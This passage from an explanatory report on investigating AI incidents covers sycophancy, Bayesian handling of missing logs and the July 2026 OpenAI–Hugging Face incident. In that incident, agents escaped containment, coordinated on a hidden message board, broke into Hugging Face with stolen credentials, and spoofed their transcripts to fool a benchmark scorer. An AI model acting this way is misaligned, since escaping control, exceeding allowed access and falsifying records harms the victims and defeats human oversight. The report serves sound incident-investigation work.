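
OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is more cautious about the cause. The update combined several changes, including to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence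 of a broad effect.

Pre-release testing missed the problem because no test that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, though people may like a model because it flatters them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial.

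A week after the release, OpenAI could say only that the changes "may have played a part". Restoring the old model had reversed all the changes at once, which implicated the update as a whole rather than any particular change. Earlier tests had examined changes separately, but they did not measure sycophancy and could not show what the changes would do together.

OpenAI could have settled the question by returning to the checkpoint from before the update and training a separate model with each combination of the three named changes. Each of the eight versions would need several runs and a sycophancy test like the one for OLMo. Training only the full update and three versions that each left out one change would take fewer runs, but could miss a change whose effect another one duplicated. Neither report includes results from such an experiment.

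### Why outsiders can rarely do this work

An outside investigator usually has access only to the finished model. Even if the weights are public, the developer may not have released the earlier checkpoints, the training data or the rewards. Blank and colleagues limited their study to two model families because few developers publish both checkpoints and data from the later stages of training. Højmark and colleagues needed OpenAI's cooperation to study o3.

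Computing power is the other obstacle. The coding-style experiments on o3 alone required retraining 36 copies of each of the four checkpoints, 144 models in total. Rosser and Lee had too little computing power to repeat the full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Outside investigators such as METR can ask developers for more access, but for the largest models the developer would probably still have to do the retraining.

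The company in the invoice case could do little more than replay the forged invoice with the provider's previous model, if that model is still available, and see whether the agent pays less often. A difference would suggest that the tendency is new, but two releases usually differ in so many ways that the company could not tell which part of the training was responsible.

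## State how sure the finding is when records are missing

Many investigations end with some evidence still missing. The company in the invoice case cannot inspect its model's training, and it may not have kept everything its agent read. Its investigators can still reach a finding, but they have to work out how much the missing evidence weakens it.

Suppose the investigators don't yet know whether the forged invoice, or anything else the agent opened, contained hidden instructions. The harness stored 60% of the tool results, which contain the text of the emails and documents the agent read. A search program that catches 95% of hidden instructions finds none in the stored results.

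### What an empty search is worth

A likelihood ratio states how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' theorem uses it to update the odds of an explanation:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the investigators start at even odds, or 50%, that hidden text caused the payment. If it did, the search had a 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% chance of finding the text and a 43% chance of finding nothing. If the agent read no hidden text, the search was certain to find nothing, assuming it never raises false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 0.43 ÷ 1 = 0.43. The odds become 0.43 to 1, a probability of 0.43 ÷ 1.43, or about 30%.

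If the harness had stored everything, the search would have missed the text only 5% of the time. The probability would then be 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5%.

The 30% is an average of two cases. The probability is 5% if the document that mattered is among the stored results, but still 50% if it is among the missing ones, which the search did not cover. Investigators should therefore find out which results are missing, for example by listing the tool calls that have no stored result, before they rely on an overall figure for coverage.

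### When the gaps are not random

The 30% also depends on the decisive result being as likely to survive as any other. Suppose the harness saves results in batches and crashed during the failed run before saving the last one. Coverage is still 60%, but the agent would probably have read the hidden text just before paying, and results from that late in the run survive only one time in ten. The search then had a 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% chance of finding the text. The likelihood ratio is 0.905, and the probability falls only from 50% to 48%.

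The search for Air France flight 447 went wrong in a similar way. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. French investigators then asked a team of analysts for a probability map of the seabed. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how they made it. Each failed search lowered the probability that the wreck was in the area searched, and lowered it more if the search had been likely to find a wreck there.

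In one of those searches, crews had listened for the beacons attached to the two flight recorders. The team gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, ships passing close enough would detect at least one 92% of the time. If they always survived or failed together, the figure was 72%. The team settled on 77%, so on the map it cut the weight of the area the ships had covered to 23% of its earlier value. The wreck was in that area, and both beacons had probably failed. Because the team had doubts about the beacons, it had also drawn a second map that assumed neither worked, and that map gave the wreck's position a high probability. A new search in 2011 found the wreck within a week.

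Stone and colleagues also took two precautions that AI investigators could copy. They capped their estimates of sensor performance at 90%, because manufacturers' figures had proved optimistic in earlier searches. They also allowed a 70% chance that the first six days of the surface search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Even a smaller allowance matters when coverage is high. If the invoice investigators have every tool result but think there is a 20% chance that their search program did not work at all, the probability of hidden text rises from 5% to 19%.

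Collecting more data does not fill a gap of this kind. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla receives data from a crashed car only if the car has a cellular connection and its antenna is undamaged. Even then, it mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in 18% of the crashes police report. Tesla's data therefore omit most minor crashes and some of the worst ones, no matter how many cars it collects data from.

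A missing record can itself be evidence if someone may have deleted it deliberately. Suppose the text of the forged invoice is missing, and ordinary faults lose 40% of records. Investigators estimate that if the invoice contained hidden text, there was a 50% chance that someone would delete the record to conceal it. The probability that the record would be missing is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% if hidden text was the cause, and 40% if it was not. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.75, which raises the probability that hidden text was the cause from 50% to 64%. But an employee might have deleted the record to hide a careless approval, whatever the invoice contained. In that case, the missing record is not evidence either way.

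All of these results depend on the starting odds, which people may dispute. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests giving readers a table that applies the same evidence to several starting points. For the empty search it would look like this:

| Probability before the search | Everything stored | 60% stored, gaps random | 60% stored, decisive result survives one time in ten |
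|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 5% | 30% | 48% |
| 80% | 17% | 63% | 78% |

### Missing data, weak detectors and causes that leave no trace

A search can come up empty for three reasons even when the suspected cause is real. The likelihood ratio combines them:

L = 1 − t × c × r

In this formula, t is the chance that the cause left a trace in this kind of record, c is the chance that the record survived, and r is the chance that the search recognises the trace. If any of these is close to zero, L is close to 1 and the empty search provides almost no evidence about the cause. The remedy depends on which one is low.

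| Problem | In the invoice case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data (low c) | The harness did not store the forged invoice | A copy from the email host |
| Unreliable detector (low r) | The search program cannot read text inside images | A better program, tested on planted examples |
| No trace (low t) | The model took "clear" to mean "pay" and wrote nothing about it | Replays with a clearer request |

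Running a second detector helps less if it tends to miss the same things as the first. Two programs that each catch 60% of hidden instructions will together miss 16% if their errors are independent, but 40% if they always miss the same ones. If the odds that a hidden instruction was present were even before the search, and neither program finds one, the probability that one was present falls to 14% in the first case and 29% in the second.

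More logging cannot help with a cause that leaves no trace, like the jam in the 737's rudder valve. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) gives experts a way to recognise this problem before they examine anything. They first estimate how probable each possible result would be under each explanation. If every result would be about equally probable under each explanation (a likelihood ratio of about 1), it advises them to tell the client that the method may not be able to answer the question. It also distinguishes the fact that an expert found none of the material from the conclusion that none was present, which may not be true.

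### What no cases in 300 transcripts can rule out

Investigators often search other runs to estimate how common a fault is. Suppose they read 300 randomly chosen transcripts and find no case in which the agent obeyed hidden text. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent transcripts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% turns the earlier 3 ÷ f rule for spotting a server fault into an upper limit on p at 95% confidence, known as the "rule of three":

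p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 transcripts the limit is 1%, so an agent that handles 200 invoices a day could still obey hidden text twice a day.

The formula assumes that the investigators would have noticed every case. If their detector catches only 60%, the limit is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.6), or about 1.7%. The 60% is also an estimate. If it came from a test in which the detector found 12 of 20 planted examples, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 36%, which would raise the limit to 2.8%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends similar caution about drug trials that report no harm, with readers asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

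The certainty of a finding also depends on how many records are missing and why. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered, burglary is at least rare, but if only 10% answered, it could be common. Suppose the 300 transcripts are all that survive from 500 runs. If the other 200 disappeared at random, the 1% limit is still about right. If they disappeared because those runs failed, every one of them could contain the fault, and the true rate could be 40%.

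### Words for probability and how readers take them

Most reports express probability in words, and several professions have defined those words. The table compares the scale in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which binds US intelligence agencies, with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and NATO. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) lists the IPCC and NATO scales.

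| Term (or nearest equivalent) | US intelligence | IPCC | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 99–100% | |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% | More than 90% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% | 60–90% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 33–66% | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% | 10–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% | Less than 10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 0–1% | |

American intelligence analysts would call a cause with a probability of 60% "likely", but climate scientists would not. The ATSB's threshold of 66% falls in the middle of the range that the American analysts call "likely", so an investigator who uses both the threshold and the American term also has to give a number.

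Forensic scientists use words for a different quantity, the likelihood ratio. On the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, a ratio of 1 to 3 means that the observations do not help to decide between two explanations, 10 to 100 means that they are "more probable" under one than the other, and 100 to 1,000 means "much more probable". With everything stored, the empty search was 20 times as probable if there was no hidden text as if there was, which counts as "more probable". With 60% stored, the ratio is only 2.3, which is in the lowest band but near enough to its edge for the expert to use judgement.

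Forensic experts report only the likelihood ratio because a court weighs it with the other evidence. Treating that ratio as the odds that the explanation is true is called the prosecutor's fallacy. An incident investigator usually has all the available evidence and no jury to pass it to, so they should also give the probability that the explanation is true.

Readers understand probability words better when the numeric range follows each word in brackets than when a separate table defines them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. On average, readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the official range followed each word in brackets. A link to a table of definitions made little difference, and in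 an earlier study of IPCC terms, readers opened such a table only one time in eight. Phrases that don't sound like official terms are especially risky. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports a quiz with over 5,000 participants in which "realistic possibility", officially 40–50% in the UK, produced the widest spread of answers.

Likelihood ratios fare worse. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* and found that a ratio of a million often changed the typical reader's odds by a factor of less than ten. In one study, 64% of readers treated "weak or limited" support for guilt as evidence of innocence, compared with 13% of those who saw a number. Explaining the ratio hardly helps. In another study, only 7 of 232 people who received an explanation clearly updated their odds correctly. The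 participants in these studies were members of the public, often in online experiments, and engineers may do better. Still, an investigator who writes that the logs offer "weak support" for a software fault should expect some managers to conclude that the software is sound.

### Report each link separately

ODNI's standard keeps likelihood, which concerns the event, apart from confidence, which concerns the evidence behind the judgement. Analysts may not combine the two in one sentence. They should also assess plausible alternatives, state the assumptions a judgement depends on, and identify evidence that would change it. A report on the invoice might set out its findings like this:

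| Claim | Probability | Confidence in the estimate | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment rule was missing from the input | Very likely (80–95%) | Moderate: the harness logged a deletion, but not the deleted text | The provider's copy of the input |
| If it was missing, this contributed to the payment | Likely (55–80%) | Moderate: the replays used a newer version of the model | Replays with the original version |
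| Hidden text contributed to the payment | Unlikely (20–45%) | Low: 40% of the tool results are missing | The original emails from the email host |
| The ambiguous request contributed to the payment | Undetermined | No estimate: nobody has interviewed the employee | The employee's account |

Separate entries keep readers from trusting a weak link because another link is strong. The report also has to define "low" and "moderate" confidence. An earlier version of ODNI's standard required confidence levels without defining them, and according to the National Intelligence University, agencies used them inconsistently as a result.

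### Undetermined causes and precautionary repairs

The main argument for an "undetermined" finding is that naming the wrong cause can end the search for the right one. After the first 737 crash, the NTSB admitted it had no conclusive evidence, which left room for the explanation it adopted ten years later. Forensic experts in England and Wales may also decline to give an opinion when they have only one side's account and nothing to compare it with.

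Critics can object that a hazard tends to stay unrepaired when its cause is left undetermined, since some organisations act only on established causes. Calling a cause "undetermined" can also become a way to avoid criticism. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. An investigator who can estimate a probability of 30% should publish it, because "undetermined" would hide the difference between 30% and 5%. Investigators should use the word as the ATSB does, when there is too little evidence for any estimate, and it does not rule out the suspected cause. When NHTSA closed an inquiry into sudden braking by Tesla cars, it stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

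Much of the objection disappears if the company decides about repairs separately, as the FAA did when it ordered new rudder valves before the NTSB had settled on a cause. Suppose a filter for hidden text costs 1,000 euros a year. If hidden text was the cause, the company expects a 20% chance of losing another 40,000 euros within a year, which the filter would prevent. The filter is worth buying if

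probability of the cause × 0.20 × 40,000 > 1,000

That is true for any probability above 12.5%. At 30% the company should install the filter, even though the same report calls hidden text an unlikely cause, while at 5% it should spend the money elsewhere. A second signature would help whatever the cause, so the case for it does not depend on this probability.

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation shows how a regulator can justify a repair despite large gaps in the data. The agency examined 956 crashes, classed 131 as indeterminate, and could not establish how often cars crashed with Autopilot engaged. But in 109 cases where a Tesla hit something in its path, the agency could measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Drivers also braked late or not at all in 82% of the incidents with suitable data. NHTSA concluded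 that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it could treat this as a safety defect without knowing the crash rate. In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering every model equipped with Autopilot.

A precautionary repair needs to be tested like any other fix. When NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it opened a separate inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The invoice company could test its filter by planting hidden text in harmless invoices.

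## Have outsiders investigate, as in the OpenAI and Hugging Face case

A company that investigates its own AI system has the most evidence and a strong interest in the result. The invoice company would rather blame its model provider, and the provider would rather blame the harness. Outside investigators have less reason to favour either explanation, but they can usually examine only what a company agrees to show them. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face shows how much they can establish with that limited access.

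During internal security tests that month, OpenAI's agents left the environment built to contain them, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specific weakness in a piece of software to obtain a hidden code. Some of its tasks are probably impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

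Hugging Face published a technical timeline in late July, and OpenAI published its report on 26 August. The same day, two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate analysis of the agents' behaviour.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent in training asked whether anyone could supply a missing file. It left this note in an internal service that gave agents access to software packages. Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

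| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI's staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents used the service to reach the internet. Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board and going online against the rules | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
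| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service | They took it offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the weakness |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board | Staff had restarted the security tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
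| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored |

The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the service as a message board. But OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents, who were deciding whether to restart the tests, did not know about the board or how much the agents were communicating.

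For the repair on 5 July, staff also answered only one of the questions an investigation has to answer: which part of the software had failed. They fixed that part, but the agents still tended to attack whatever stood between them and a solution. Some of the agents that started work on 7 July used a model trained while the earlier message board was running, and they soon found another way to communicate.

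These events are easier to recognise as warnings now that the outcome is known. An agent in a security test is supposed to attack things, so an alert about an attack may have looked like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. But OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so a different kind of incident would be a fairer test of that system.

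OpenAI identified itself as the source of the intrusion by comparing records with Hugging Face, the victim. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's presentation at a security conference. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. All three matches would have been extremely unlikely if the two companies had been investigating unrelated intrusions.

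### Three visits to OpenAI

The outside investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* how their understanding of the incident changed as the company gave them more data.

| Visit | Evidence available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
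| 30–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, with 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries arriving during the visit | Little with confidence, since they did not know how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with time to analyse them | How agents communicated and reasoned, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
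| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which they already had | Which agent wrote which message, how the large projects developed, and that agents had altered transcripts |

The 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, contained over 70,000 messages and files. The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts included the models' full reasoning traces, and many were millions of tokens long. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free.

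The early data were misleading as well as incomplete. OpenAI had assembled the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Many messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to an agent that had assigned work to many others. A report written after the planned two days would have missed both this and the altered transcripts.

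To measure how much of the activity their transcripts covered, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. With the 285 transcripts, a similar check suggested they had about 30% of the activity related to the intrusion. With the full set, they found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and the agent that probably wrote another six. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, though parts of some transcripts were missing. One failure in 100 is consistent with up to about 5% of authors being missing, so the sample supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%". The sample would also miss any agent that took part without posting a message.

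Several other things were missing from the evidence:

- **The main model:** About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never released. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so the investigators could not replay a single decision. They could query only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5%.
- **The weeks before and after:** OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The warnings in May were out of scope, and so was the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which led to the alert on 19 July.
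- **Parts of the transcripts:** The agents' working environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased about 3–4% of their activity after they had found the board. Other transcripts ended too early.
- **Times:** The transcripts did not give the time of each action. The investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

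### Transcripts the agents had altered

Agents on the message board soon worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without solving it. They then worried that ExploitGym's scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. Instead they put great effort into changing what their transcripts would show.

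Some agents succeeded in making a transcript record a command that had not run, or a result that the real command had not produced. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear examples in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small experiments and easy to recognise. The investigators found no agent that had faked a long series of actions or changed its transcript after the event.

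The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96, because the AI classifier that found them missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. An earlier search for deception had found none of the altered results. If the classifier caught 60% of the altered transcripts, for example, there would be 160, or 12%. The investigators could have estimated its detection rate by planting alterations in copies of ordinary transcripts.

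A few fake test results scattered through millions of tokens would not change the overall picture from the other findings, but skilful tampering would also be the hardest kind to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents would probably have progressed from small tests to complete concealment through intermediate stages, and they saw none. This is reasonable, but it depends on the same classifiers detecting those stages.

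The message-board data have a similar weakness. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by the 19th agents had enough control of the service that they could have edited or deleted messages fairly easily. The investigators saw only failed attempts to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from those last days.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive, but Wijk and colleagues write that spoofed results appeared in the transcripts they were given. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors receive a different record from those transcripts, or if OpenAI meant only changes to logs already saved. Neither report explains the difference, and the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Resolving this would require comparing an affected transcript with what the grader and the monitor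 received for the same run.

### A participating model as investigator

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, often with one agent directing many others. They did this even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident. The model produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators chose passages from these to check themselves.

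It made mistakes that they took some time to catch. One analysis left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents did so. Wijk and colleagues believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

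The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the behaviour, it suggested that the first analysis might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. An investigator who read only summaries like these could easily judge the agents' behaviour too favourably.

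Wijk and colleagues found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They considered the risk of lying greater than usual because the transcripts contained many examples of agents cooperating against their instructions. A model from another developer could have repeated part of the classification as a check. Two models may share some weaknesses, but the investigators could at least have read the transcripts on which the models disagreed themselves.

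### What the evidence supports

The investigation's conclusions do not all have the same support. The table sorts the main ones.

| Strength | Conclusion | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | Agents that should have been isolated cooperated, and hundreds joined the intrusion | The message board and transcripts agree. The totals of about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the intrusion are estimates |
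| Well supported | Some agents knew that the intrusion was outside their task | They wrote this in their reasoning traces, but the check of how many did so covered only 10 to 30 transcripts |
| Well supported | Some agents altered their transcripts | At least 96 clear examples |
| Tentative | Most agents joined to learn how the scorer worked | An AI analysis of 100 agents, which nobody checked carefully |
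| Tentative | Agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to software | Searches that may have missed subtle cases |
| Tentative | Impossible tasks led agents to misbehave | A strong association, but no experiment on the main model |
| Tentative | Training had rewarded similar behaviour | OpenAI's own review, which was outside the investigators' scope |
| Unanswered | Whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Out of scope |
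| Unanswered | Why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July | The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs |
| Unanswered | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs were adequate | Out of scope |

The link to impossible tasks rests partly on figures from OpenAI. In its tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. However, agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and an agent with an impossible task has more cause to keep going. To separate the effect of impossible tasks from that of longer reasoning,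 someone would have to give the same agents solvable and impossible tasks with equal amounts of reasoning.

OpenAI reports one relevant experiment, in which agents in a new version of the test were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they used the harness and system prompt of one of its commercial products. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and does not name the model it tested. It identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another.

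#### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding or stealing the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In the AI analysis, 97 of 100 agents showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The analysis classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of agents and solutions or attempts for about 30%.

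Those categories overlap, so the order of events is better evidence. The investigators told Forlini that the agents could already generate the answer to any task before they attacked, so they had little reason to steal it (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). If the agents were looking for information about the scorer instead, storing the solutions more securely would not deter them.

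Neither report includes the prompt. Wijk and colleagues write that it contained a clear instruction to use only the intended weakness and a warning that agents would fail otherwise. Forlini points out that because OpenAI left out the wording, outsiders cannot check whether the prompt also set limits on attacking other systems. As in the UK AISI tests, the exact instructions are an obvious possible cause to confirm or rule out.

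#### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company was then still assessing whether customer or partner data was affected. It published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The reconstruction, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It starts two days before the intrusion begins in OpenAI's report, but the dates need not conflict, because Hugging Face drew on logs from an outside computing service that the agents took over on 9 July and later used in the attack. The total is a minimum because it includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

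Hugging Face described "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models, whereas Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents. Victims of such an attack may see only a stream of requests and have little evidence of how many agents sent them. The accounts also differ on smaller points. OpenAI says an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues say it found two. OpenAI is probably the better source for this number, since the outside investigators concentrated on behaviour and relied on the two companies for some technical details.

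*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face also publicly corrected its account, later changing the stated length of the attack and its description of the datasets involved. On 30 July it clarified that an unknown third party, not the makers of the benchmark whose name the computing service used, had set up the service.

The three accounts draw on one another, so they are not independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, as Fortune (2026) reported, and used the outside investigation in its own report. When the accounts agree on a technical detail, they may all be repeating the same source. Their agreement is most convincing where each is based on its own records, as with the matching credentials on 20 July.

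### The dispute over independence

While OpenAI's own inquiry was under way, Fortune (2026) reported its promise of a thorough review with external advisors. The terms it agreed with METR and Redwood gave it considerable control:

- It set the dates and agreed a list of seven questions, one of which it had added itself.
- It supplied the evidence, the premises and the model that did most of the analysis.
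- It could remove any information that was not already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.
- It allowed the investigators to quote no more than thirty passages from the models' reasoning word for word, although their private report had over a hundred.
- It commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

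OpenAI added the question of whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. Any investigator would want to ask this, but it also invites an answer that puts some of the responsibility on a benchmark other people wrote.

Critics argued online that nobody in any other industry would call such a report independent. OpenAI could have ended the arrangement at any time, and METR's chances of investigating the next incident depend on the company's goodwill. Some objected most to the narrow scope and asked why nobody outside the company had examined the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Others thought it unacceptable to rely on a model that had taken part in the incident. Several of these critics praised the investigators and criticized OpenAI instead.

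The investigators took no payment apart from free model credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so. They also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls they made during drafting and editing. They still stand by their conclusions. They think OpenAI was forthcoming and set a good precedent, especially by giving them more data when they showed that the first sets were incomplete.

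The report contains findings that OpenAI had reason to dislike, including the altered transcripts and an explanation of the agents' motives that differs from OpenAI's. The company's right to redact is not a good reason to dismiss these findings. The limits on the investigation's scope are a more serious problem than the right to redact. OpenAI never agreed to let the investigators assess its response to the June and July alerts, so there was no criticism of that response to redact, and the absence of criticism is not evidence that the response was sound.

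### What METR asks for

On 28 July 2026, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a framework for investigating AI agents after an incident. Under the framework, investigators should find out what happened, whether the behaviour belongs to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, they should then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, establish whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes.

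This requires much more access than METR received at OpenAI:

| What the framework asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | A little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
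| An investigation of causes in training | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

METR accepts that a narrower investigation can come first and give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was an investigation of this kind, and it established much of what the agents did and some of why they did it, but not where their tendency to do it came from. OpenAI's own review found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model, and that some of these attempts earned rewards. As with the goblins, this makes training a likely but untested contributor.

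In September, METR agreed to spend eight weeks on the incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. That is much closer to the length METR's framework calls for. The extra time will help most if METR can replay the models under its own conditions, because the main disagreements are about what the models believed.

### What transport investigators can demand

The NTSB can investigate an accident without being invited. US law lets it enter the site, inspect records, test equipment and compel witnesses to testify, and the board itself decides what to investigate and what to conclude.

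| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | The NTSB after an air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the investigation | An agreement with the company | Federal law |
| Who sets the questions | The company and the investigators | The board |
| Evidence | What the company provides | Whatever the board requires, by subpoena if necessary |
| The company's influence on the report | Comments and redactions | Expert help with the facts, and its own proposed findings |
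| Who can exclude whom | The company can end the investigators' access | The board can exclude the company |

The board still relies heavily on the companies it investigates. Under its party system, it invites manufacturers, airlines, unions and others to send technical experts, who help collect and interpret the facts. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party, and the parties take no part in the board's final analysis. After the 737 accidents, for example, Boeing contributed technical work and also offered the explanation of the Eastwind flight that the board rejected.

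The 2000 RAND study of the board warned that parties facing lawsuits have a conflict of interest. The board can discipline parties that break its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company had released information about it. In 2024 it restricted Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown out of a 737, because the company had discussed the investigation with journalists.

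An AI investigation body would probably depend on companies even more than the NTSB does. The NTSB can take a rudder valve to a laboratory of its choice, but a large AI model needs specialised hardware and sometimes the developer's own software to run. Its weights are also valuable and, in a case like this one, dangerous if stolen. The body might have to work on the developer's premises, as METR did, but with the legal right to choose which experiments to run.

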